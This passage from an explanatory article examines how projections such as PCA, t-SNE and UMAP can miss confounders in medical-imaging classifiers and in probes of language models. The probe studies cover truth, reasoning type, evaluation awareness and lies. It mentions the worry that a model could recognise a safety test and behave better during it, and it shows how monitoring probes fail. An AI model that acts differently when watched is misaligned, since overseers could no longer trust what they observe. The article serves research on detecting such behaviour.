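where the sum runs over every combination of centre and diagnosis. It is zero if the two are independent. The result was 0.065 for the centre and 0.010 for the manufacturer. Mutual information directly tests for an association with the diagnosis, without which neither variable could be a confounder, and the result doesn't depend on the choice of layer or projection.

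Qiu and colleagues call both associations negligible, which is fair for the manufacturer but less clear for the centre. If they used natural logarithms, as common software does, knowing the centre removes about 6% of the uncertainty about the diagnosis, and knowing the manufacturer removes about 1%. But with two equally large hospitals and two equally common diagnoses, the centre's score of 0.065 would mean that 68% of one hospital's patients were sick and 32% of the other's. The two-hospital collection, with 90% and 10%, has a score of 0.37. The score is also an average, so it can hide an extreme centre. A single centre that supplied about 4% of the participants, all with Alzheimer's, would produce 0.065 by itself. The paper's counts of each diagnosis at each centre would show such a case.

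Neither score covers other variables, such as field strength. The best evidence that the network didn't depend on something peculiar to NACC is that it also worked on OASIS, a separate study. Its AUC for separating people with normal cognition from everyone else was 0.844 on NACC and 0.846 on OASIS. For separating Alzheimer's from other dementias, the AUC fell from 0.766 to 0.694, but OASIS had only 22 patients with other dementias.

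Even when t-SNE doesn't distort the embeddings, a plot can miss a confounder that causes little variance or coincides with the label. Long training can also hide a confounder by shrinking the differences within each class.

### A direction with little variance

Suppose an embedding has four uncorrelated coordinates. Two vary a lot for reasons that don't matter to the classifier, such as head size. Disease moves the third by plus or minus 1, and the scanner moves the fourth by plus or minus 0.2.

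| Coordinate | Variance | Share of variance | Output weight | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 9 | 64.1% | 0 | 0 |
| Irrelevant | 4 | 28.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Disease | 1 | 7.1% | 1 | ±1 |
| Scanner | 0.04 | 0.3% | 20 | ±4 |

The first two principal components are the irrelevant coordinates. They account for about 93% of the variance but show neither the disease nor the scanner. Yet the scanner determines every prediction. Sick and healthy patients score 5 and 3, respectively, on machine A, and −3 and −5 on machine B, so the classifier labels everyone scanned on A as sick and everyone scanned on B as healthy.

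Labelling such a plot "93% of variance" could easily give readers false confidence. t-SNE would also miss the scanner effect, because the scanner has almost no influence on which points are neighbours. The average squared distance between two random points is about 28, and using different scanners adds only 0.16.

Plotting later components would eventually reveal the scanner here, but a real embedding may have 2,048 of them. Using the output weights is more efficient. Neuhaus and colleagues multiply each coordinate by its weight before PCA, which here changes the four variances to 0, 0, 1 and 16. The scanner becomes the first component, with 94% of the variance. A strip plot of the scores also reveals the scanner, because the two scanners' scores are 8 apart within either class.

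A real network can give very different amounts of variance to features that do the same job. *Representation biases* (2025) reports on a model that had to classify inputs by an easy feature and by a hard one. The easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the penultimate layer and the hard one only about 5%, although the output layer's task was the same for both. PCA would therefore pick out the easy feature first.

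The bias toward easier features often helps in a search for confounders, because a shortcut tends to be the easier feature. A projection is more likely to miss a nuisance variable that is hard to extract, such as a subtle texture left by a scanner's software, if easier features fill the first few components. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) warns that autoencoders trained to reconstruct a network's embeddings also favour features with high variance and may neglect others that matter to the network's computation.

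A weight of 20 may be unusual in a network trained end to end. Training commonly penalises large weights, which favours enlarging a useful coordinate over multiplying a tiny one by 20. A classifier built on a frozen foundation model can't change the embeddings, so if the scanner's trace in them is small, the classifier can only exploit it with a large weight. This kind of hidden confounder therefore seems more likely in classifiers built on frozen models.

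### A confounder that matches the label

If hospital A supplied only sick patients and hospital B only healthy ones, colouring the points by hospital gives the same picture as colouring them by diagnosis. Probes and permutation tests can't separate the two variables either. If the match is imperfect, only the healthy patients from hospital A and the sick patients from hospital B make it possible to tell the variables apart.

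*The effect of dataset confounding on predictions of deep neural networks* (Garcia Santa Cruz, Husch and Hertel) tested how much harm a confounder does when it matches the diagnosis to different degrees. The team combined chest X-rays of children from a hospital in Guangzhou, China, with X-rays of adults from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States. Both sources included people with and without pneumonia. The team trained networks on mixes in which the age group matched the diagnosis in 100%, 95% or 85% of images, and on a balanced mix. They built two versions of each unbalanced mix, one with pneumonia mostly in adults and one with it mostly in children. They tested every network on a balanced set with about 158 images of each kind.

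The table gives the share of each kind of image that a ResNet-50 classified correctly. Below the first row, each figure comes from the mix in which that kind was rare or absent. (The paper numbers its mixes inconsistently, so this arrangement relies on its statement that the networks failed on kinds missing from training.)

| Match in training | Sick children | Healthy adults | Healthy children | Sick adults |
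|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (balanced) | 88.0% | 66.0% | 96.9% | 75.3% |
| 85% | 77.2% | 23.3% | 94.3% | 3.8% |
| 95% | 59.5% | 1.9% | 85.5% | 1.3% |
| 100% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.6% |

With a complete match, the networks got nearly every image of the missing kinds wrong. But on test images with the same mix as the training data, the AUC tended to be higher with strong and complete matching than with the balanced mix. Two other network designs gave almost identical results.

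The children's images held up much better than the adults' at 85% and 95%. Pneumonia was also easier to recognise in children, with an AUC of 0.99 after balanced training, compared with 0.77 in adults. This would explain the difference, because at an 85% match the age group favours one answer by 5.7 to 1, and only clear signs of disease can outweigh that.

Even the network that missed 40% of the sick children had an AUC of 0.98 among children. It almost always ranked sick children above healthy ones, but it gave all children such low scores that many sick ones fell below the threshold. Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues didn't plot embeddings, but the high AUC suggests that a plot of the children alone might have shown a convincing separation by disease. Someone looking at that plot would have missed the effect of age.

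In a held-out set of 200 images, a 95% match between the confounder and the label leaves only ten images that break the pattern, too few to rule out a moderate effect. Even if a network classifies all ten correctly, its true error rate on such images could be as high as 26%, because a network with that error rate would get all ten right about 5% of the time. If the match is complete, the researcher has to find images that break the pattern elsewhere, such as scans of sick patients from hospital B. Adding them to a PCA plot will show whether the clusters follow the hospital or the disease.

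Nuisance variables can also be confounded with one another. In this experiment all the children came from Guangzhou and all the adults from the NIH, so colouring the projection by age, country or equipment would produce the same picture. The team acknowledges that scanners and image processing may have contributed to what it treats as an effect of age. A balanced mix of children and adults solves the problem for the diagnosis but leaves unclear which of these variables a network had been using.

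Published studies have used this kind of data. Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues cite an earlier review which found that the most common combination in peer-reviewed COVID-19 studies was healthy controls from the Guangzhou children and adult patients.

### Variation that disappears during training

Training often continues after a network classifies every training image correctly, because the loss, which training minimises, can still fall. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, examined this late phase in three types of image network on seven standard datasets. The last-layer embeddings of training images with the same label kept moving closer to their class average. They call this and three related patterns neural collapse.

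One way to measure it is the ratio

V = (average of ‖h − μ‖²) / (average of ‖μ − m‖²),

where μ is the average embedding of an image's class and m is the average of the class averages. Suppose the averages for sick and healthy patients are 10 apart, and the hospital moves each embedding 2 units from its class average. Then V is 4/25, or 0.16, and a plot shows two hospital clusters within each class, 4 units apart. If further training reduces the hospital's effect to 0.05 units, V falls to 0.0001. The hospital clusters are now 0.1 units apart on a plot more than 10 units wide, and they look like a single dot.

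A network can reach this state while relying on the hospital to classify new patients. In the two-hospital collection, it could use the hospital to classify 900 images and memorise the other 100. After complete collapse, all 500 sick patients would lie at one point and all 500 healthy patients at another, just as if the network had learned to recognise the disease. But a new healthy patient from hospital A could be placed with the sick patients.

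Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) observed part of this process in *Navigate Beyond Shortcuts*. They used a version of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, in which 95% of the images in each class had a misleading feature that matched the label. In roughly the first 60 of 500 passes through the data, the network organised its embeddings by the misleading feature. It then fitted the remaining 5%, and the loss fell to zero, but the network stayed inaccurate on test images that broke the match. The collapse was also incomplete, because the embeddings of those images did not converge properly. Some trace of the confounding may therefore remain visible even after long training.

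Subclusters can also survive within a class that seems to have collapsed. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs, such as "aeroplane or dog", and trained a ResNet-18 on the five labels. A PCA plot of all the training images showed five compact clusters. But t-SNE plots of one pair at a time separated the two original classes, even after the model had trained for 1,000 passes through the data.

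t-SNE can do this because it ignores the overall scale of the distances, and here the clusters it enlarged were real. Yang and colleagues divided each pair automatically into two clusters, used the clusters as labels, and trained a linear classifier on the embeddings. It recognised the ten original classes in new images with over 93% accuracy, once they had matched each cluster to the class that fitted best.

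Scans from different hospitals may be harder to separate than aeroplanes and dogs. When the team merged similar classes, some stayed mixed, such as bicycles with motorcycles and crabs with lobsters. Two scans of the same disease from different hospitals may be even more alike. The subclusters also depended on the training settings, and they didn't appear in VGG, another type of network. Plotting each class separately is therefore worth doing, but if the plot uses training images, finding no subclusters is only weak evidence that there is no hidden confounder.

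### Do held-out data and earlier layers help?

Held-out images are the better-supported remedy. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, trained several networks on five image datasets and measured V on the training and test images. The training images often collapsed, but V always stayed well above zero on the test images, so a plot of test images can still show differences within each class.

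But the experiment did not include a nuisance variable, so it can't show whether the remaining differences would reveal a hospital. Another of the team's results suggests that some useful detail fades. They trained networks to make a coarse distinction, such as animals against objects, saved copies at different stages, and then retrained each copy to recognise the individual classes. The copies that had collapsed more did worse on new images. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the 93% that Yang's team achieved, because the animals resemble one another more than an aeroplane resembles a dog, and Hui and colleagues retrained the whole network instead of reading its existing embeddings.

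There is much less evidence for earlier layers. Hui and colleagues report one preliminary experiment, which used 1,000 images of handwritten digits and a small network with three hidden layers. The last hidden layer collapsed first and most, the middle one later and less, and the first one least. An earlier layer may therefore keep hospital clusters that have disappeared from the last one. But the later layers may discard that information, as Stojnić and colleagues found for information about image compression.

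Another option is to plot scores from a copy of the network saved early in training. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023) analyses a two-layer network mathematically and concludes that, if the images that follow the misleading pattern greatly outnumber the exceptions, the network's outputs nearly separate the two groups early in training. This fits what Wang's team saw in the first 60 passes. A strip plot of the early scores might therefore reveal a difference between hospitals that is not visible in the final training plot. However, this requires a saved early copy, and the plot shows what the network relied on at that point, which may have changed by the end of training.

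Collapse may not be a common problem. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, looked for it on four benchmarks with known confounders, including Waterbirds, where the background of a photograph usually matches the type of bird. They started from pretrained networks, as many medical projects do, and found no strong evidence of collapse, even after more than three times the usual amount of training. Their measure of variation within classes differed by less than a factor of ten between training and held-out images.

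For the image networks, Hill and colleagues measured the 100,352 numbers that a ResNet-50 produces for each image before it averages over the 49 positions in its grid. The averaged embedding that researchers usually plot could have collapsed further. Computing V for that embedding on both training and held-out images is easy. If V is much lower on the training images, a plot of the training images may hide differences between hospitals.

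## Do projections expose confounded probes of language models?

A language model's output doesn't reliably reflect the information inside the model. The model may repeat a common misconception or play a character who insists that the Earth is flat. Some researchers also worry that a model could recognise a safety test and behave better during it than in ordinary use. They therefore train probes on the model's embeddings (usually called activations or hidden states in this field) to predict whether a statement is true, or whether the model recognises that it is being tested.

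A probe trained to distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones is a classifier, so it can be confounded like any other. If every test prompt in its training data is a multiple-choice question and every ordinary prompt is a chat message, the probe may only detect multiple-choice questions. The fault is then in the probe and its training data, and the language model may be working normally.

A projection exposed one such fault very clearly, but the researchers had planted it and it was unrelated to the label. When the nuisance variable coincided with the label, specially designed test prompts have been much more useful than projections.

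### Random words in film reviews

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, studied probes trained without labels, which can help when people don't know the right answers or what a model knows. The method begins with contrast pairs. To make one, the researcher takes two copies of a film review and adds a sentence to each, calling the review positive in one and negative in the other, so that exactly one of the added sentences is correct. The researcher then records the model's embedding of each copy.

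The method then standardises the "positive" copies using their own mean and standard deviation, and the "negative" copies using theirs. This removes the obvious difference between the copies, the added word. Ideally, the largest remaining difference is whether the copy is correct.

The team tried three ways of finding it. One applied PCA to the differences between the paired embeddings and classified each review by the sign of the first component. Another used k-means to form two clusters. The third, contrast-consistent search (CCS), trains a probe that outputs probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ for the two copies and minimises the sum over all reviews of

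[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small when the probe is confident. But a probe can make both terms zero for every review by tracking any yes/no property of the reviews, not just truth. It outputs p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when a review has the property and the reverse when it doesn't. Farquhar and colleagues proved that CCS therefore can't distinguish truth from an arbitrary property by its loss alone.

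In an experiment, Farquhar and colleagues added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. They used layer 30 of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and ran each method with 50 random seeds. Without the extra words, all three methods predicted the reviews' sentiment well. With them, accuracy on sentiment fell to chance, 50%. PCA and k-means predicted the added word instead. CCS gave mixed results, but identified the word perfectly in a substantial number of runs. They report similar results with other models, including T5-11B and a version of it trained to follow instructions.

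A plot of the first three principal components showed why. The points grouped prominently by word and less prominently by sentiment. The model had encoded both, and the unsupervised methods detected the larger difference. Logistic regression with sentiment labels still worked well.

The plot was easy to read because the words were random. They were a nuisance variable but not a confounder, so each word's group contained both positive and negative reviews. Someone who didn't know about the words would probably have noticed them after reading a few texts from each group.

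In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, again assigned at random. The methods predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment, and the points in the PCA plot grouped by her opinion. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe may only detect whether the word in Alice's opinion matches the word at the end of the prompt, so this result doesn't prove that the model represents what Alice believes. Colouring the points by her opinion would produce the same picture under either explanation.

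In another experiment, the task was to identify the topic of a text, and the prompt showed Alice always answering wrongly about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS runs copied her wrong answers. PCA and k-means stayed accurate, so their scores gave no sign of a problem, but the PCA plot showed four clusters, divided by topic choice and by whether the text was about a company. A detector could have followed either division. However, company texts were already somewhat separate without Alice's bias in the prompt, so the clusters may partly reflect the subject matter.

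### Normalising within clusters

Both copies of a review end with "Banana", so subtracting one embedding from the other should cancel the word out, yet it still affects these methods. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, suggest that the effect remains because the model also encodes combinations, such as "positive" together with "Banana".

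Suppose the difference between the two copies has two coordinates. The first is 7 for Banana reviews and 3 for Shed reviews. The second is 1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones. Subtracting the overall mean of 5 from the first coordinate leaves 2 and −2. The first coordinate then has a variance of 4 and the second has a variance of 1, so the first principal component separates the reviews by word. If the researcher instead subtracts 7 from the first coordinate of the Banana reviews and 3 from that of the Shed reviews, it becomes 0 for every review and only the sentiment difference remains.

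Laurito and colleagues automated this correction. They averaged the two embeddings in each pair, clustered the averages, and standardised the embeddings separately within each cluster. Averaging is meant to cancel the difference between correct and incorrect copies, so that the clusters don't depend on it. On Mistral-7B, the correction raised average accuracy on reviews with random words from 53% to 77% for CCS and from 51% to 81% for the PCA method. Logistic regression with labels reached 94%. In the PCA plots, the first component separated the embeddings by random word before the correction and by sentiment after it.

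The correction works best when the nuisance variable is unrelated to the label. If most of the Banana reviews had been positive, subtracting their mean would also have removed much of the sentiment, just as subtracting each hospital's average removed much of the disease signal. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate a model's knowledge from the answers it would give in the role of a character. They also couldn't reproduce the failure of CCS when they repeated the company experiment on three models.

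### Three clean clusters with two explanations

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe a case where the nuisance variable matches the label completely in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*. They gave Qwen3-14B three types of problem, 250 of each: deductive (applying rules), inductive (generalising from patterns) and abductive (choosing the best explanation). A UMAP plot of the embeddings at layer 32 of 40 showed three cleanly separated clusters, and a linear probe identified the type with 100% accuracy.

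But each type of problem came from a different dataset, with its own vocabulary and style. One dataset offered two answers per question and the others offered four. Colouring the plot by dataset would give the same picture as colouring it by type of reasoning, and a probe trained to identify the dataset also scored 100%.

The team then used regression to subtract everything in the embeddings that they could predict from the dataset, the number of options and the response length. Accuracy fell to about 33.5% (chance is 33.3%), and they concluded that format entirely explained the clusters.

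That conclusion is too strong. Because each dataset contains only one type of reasoning, subtracting the effect of the dataset also removes any average difference between the types, whether or not it is real. Accuracy would have fallen to about chance even if the model encoded the type of reasoning. Sahoo and colleagues concede that their regression may remove genuine signal, and they leave to future work a version that subtracts only the effects of the number of options and the length.

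The other evidence is weak too. Shifting the embeddings from one problem type's average towards another's corrected 40.0% of previously wrong answers, compared with 31.7% for random shifts. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the test used at most 15 problems. Problems of all three types in the same format would be a better test.

Templates can also make a plot look unusually clear. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025), PCA of Llama-3.1-8B embeddings separated true from false templated statements about cities almost completely by layer 14. With more varied claims, true and false ones overlapped at every layer. A template keeps most of the text constant, so truth can be one of the largest remaining differences. In varied text, subject and wording probably account for more of the variance.

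### A test with four kinds of prompt

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use. Researchers usually train probes for it by contrasting benchmark questions with requests from real users, but benchmark questions also have a distinctive layout. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) separated format from context through experimental design instead of looking at a plot.

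Devbunova trained such a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and then tested it on two other kinds of prompt: user requests that another language model, DeepSeek-V3, had rewritten as benchmark questions, and opening lines from MuTual, a benchmark of everyday dialogues. The table shows how often the probe at layer 24 classified each kind as an evaluation.

| Prompts | Intended context | Usual training | Training on all four kinds |
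|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Evaluation | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| User requests | Ordinary use | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | Ordinary use | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Opening lines of dialogues | Evaluation | 0.0% | 100.0% |

With the usual training, the probe followed the layout almost perfectly. The results were similar at other layers. Length can't explain the near-perfect separation of the first two kinds, because Devbunova matched their lengths. Formal language doesn't seem to matter either, since rewriting the user requests in an academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect.

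Projecting the original two kinds of prompt could not have shown this fault, because format and context coincided there. Suppose an embedding's first coordinate, h₁, is 3 for a benchmark layout and −3 for a free-form layout, and its second, h₂, is 1 for an evaluation and −1 for ordinary use. Benchmark questions are then at (3, 1) and user requests at (−3, −1). A probe trained on these two points gets a score proportional to 3h₁ + h₂, and the plot shows two clusters that could reflect either format or context. The rewritten requests, at (3, −1), score 8, close to the benchmark questions' 10, so the probe classifies them as evaluations.

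If a PCA plot included all four kinds of prompt in equal numbers, the first component would capture layout, and the rewritten requests would appear near the benchmark questions. This is an inference from the design, because Devbunova reports no such plot. In real embeddings, another property, such as topic, could dominate the first components. Plotting the probe's scores for each kind of prompt would avoid that problem.

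The second probe may have learned to recognise the datasets rather than evaluations. It classified all the opening lines from everyday dialogues as evaluations, although they contain no obvious sign of a test. Within each format, all the ordinary prompts derive from one collection of user requests and all the evaluation prompts come from elsewhere. The fall from 94.5% to 7.2% shows that the probe no longer relies on format alone, but it may now rely on another confounder. Testing it on prompts from new sources would help to show whether it does. Devbunova also notes that the study covers only one model and linear probes, and that some of the prompts are only stand-ins for the intended kind.

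### Lie detectors that follow instructions

Probes for lies have a similar problem. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight existing probes on models playing characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They defined a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model says as a normal assistant, even if it fits the character.

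At first, the honest answers came with an ordinary assistant prompt and the false ones with a character prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. The team then put both kinds of answer after the same character prompt. In another test, the correct answer broke an instruction that the wrong answer followed. For instance, the model was told to answer in square brackets, but the correct answer was in round ones. The table gives the AUC on Llama 3.3 70B for three of the existing probes and a new one.

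| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Truth against instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| The model's answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Statements plus instructions to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

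An AUC near zero means that the probe almost always ranked the wrong answer as more truthful. A single check can easily give false reassurance. The third probe, for example, kept its accuracy when the prompts were the same but did worst when the truthful answer broke an instruction. Seven of the eight existing probes scored below 0.5 on that last test. The eighth scored 0.956 but gave reversed results on other tests.

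The new probe's training data included questions whose prompts required the wrong answer, so obeying the prompt no longer always meant telling the truth. As von Klinski and colleagues say, this makes its perfect score on the last test unsurprising. Its 0.976 with the character prompts is better evidence, since it never trained on those characters. But other confounders probably remain. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three of the team's tests for specific confounders, but only 0.171 when both answers followed the same character prompt.

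### Whitening the embeddings

Those repairs require someone to think of the confounder first. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) proposes whitening the embeddings, which doesn't require this. Whitening transforms the embeddings so that every direction has the same variance and no two coordinates are correlated. Standardising each coordinate separately can leave them correlated.

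It can help because of the usual penalty on large weights. If the layout moves an embedding by 3 and the context moves it by 1, a probe needs a weight of only 1/3 on the layout to change the score by 1, but a weight of 1 on the context. The penalty depends on the squared weights, so using the layout costs 1/9 as much. In general, if v is the weight on a direction after whitening and λ is the direction's original variance, the penalty on the unwhitened data is proportional to

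v²/λ.

Whitening sets λ to 1 in every direction, which removes the advantage of high-variance directions. Without whitening, a probe tends to favour the same directions that the first components of a PCA plot show, which is a reason to take those components seriously.

On Waterbirds, the bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, whitening raised accuracy on the worst-classified combination of bird and background by 13.5 percentage points. It also helped on photographs of celebrities. The only text dataset was MNLI, the sentence pairs in which negation words are a misleading cue. Whitening the embeddings of BERT, an older language model, made no statistically significant difference there. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation may not be a high-variance feature and may sometimes be needed to answer correctly.

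Whitening assumes that the misleading features have high variance. If truth dominates the embeddings, as it seems to in the templated statements about cities, whitening removes an advantage that the probe should keep. It also can't help when format and context coincide completely, because nothing in the data indicates which one the probe should use. Whitening can also inflate noise when there are few examples relative to the number of dimensions. The reasoning experiment on Qwen3-14B had 750 problems and 5,120-dimensional embeddings, so whitening would need a carefully adjusted estimate of the variances, which Holstege and colleagues used in their tests.

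### How much depends on the wording?

The wording of the training prompts can determine what a probe finds, even when the layout doesn't change. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) wrote six ways of announcing an evaluation and six ways of presenting ordinary use, and placed the same tasks inside each. For each of the 36 combinations, he subtracted the average embedding of the ordinary prompts from that of the evaluation prompts. Each resulting direction serves as a probe, and researchers have used the accuracy of such probes to compare how aware different models are of being evaluated.

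When Noël built two directions from the same wording but different tasks, they were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions from different wordings had a cosine similarity of only 0.37.

The wording of the ordinary prompts also changed how the probe's score varied with model size. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between score and size was +0.94 with one wording, −0.02 with another and −0.82 with a third, although the evaluation wording was the same each time. Four models are very few, but each wording's trend was similar when Noël measured it on separate halves of the test items, and correlations of both signs also appeared in two other model families. Two earlier studies had disagreed about whether awareness rises or falls with size, and both answers lie within the range he found.

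The 400 test items were also confounded by format, since the evaluation items were multiple-choice questions and the others were real user requests. A classifier that only counted words separated them with an AUC of 0.993. Noël also built directions with the same procedure but randomly reversed the labels, which removed any consistent information about evaluation. These directions scored 70% to 116% of the values published in one of the earlier studies.

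Some changes of wording matter less. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) tested a probe for whether a question is answerable, and five small changes to the prompt template made little difference. Changing what the prompt asks for seems to matter more. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), truth probes trained on bare statements mostly pointed in quite different directions from probes trained on prompts that asked the model to judge correctness. The bare-statement probes also transferred inconsistently to the other prompts, and did better on arithmetic than on facts.

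A projection of prompts with a single wording can't show this dependence. A more informative plot would include several wordings, each in its own colour, with an arrow from the average ordinary prompt to the average evaluation prompt for each combination. Arrows that point in clearly different directions would be a warning, but arrows that look parallel in two dimensions may still differ in the others.

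To compare models, Noël recommends averaging over many wordings and reporting the score for each. He estimates that about nine wordings are enough for a conventional level of reliability if the models really differ as much as the published scores suggest. For the much smaller differences he measured among the Qwen2.5 models, no number of wordings would be enough without more test items.
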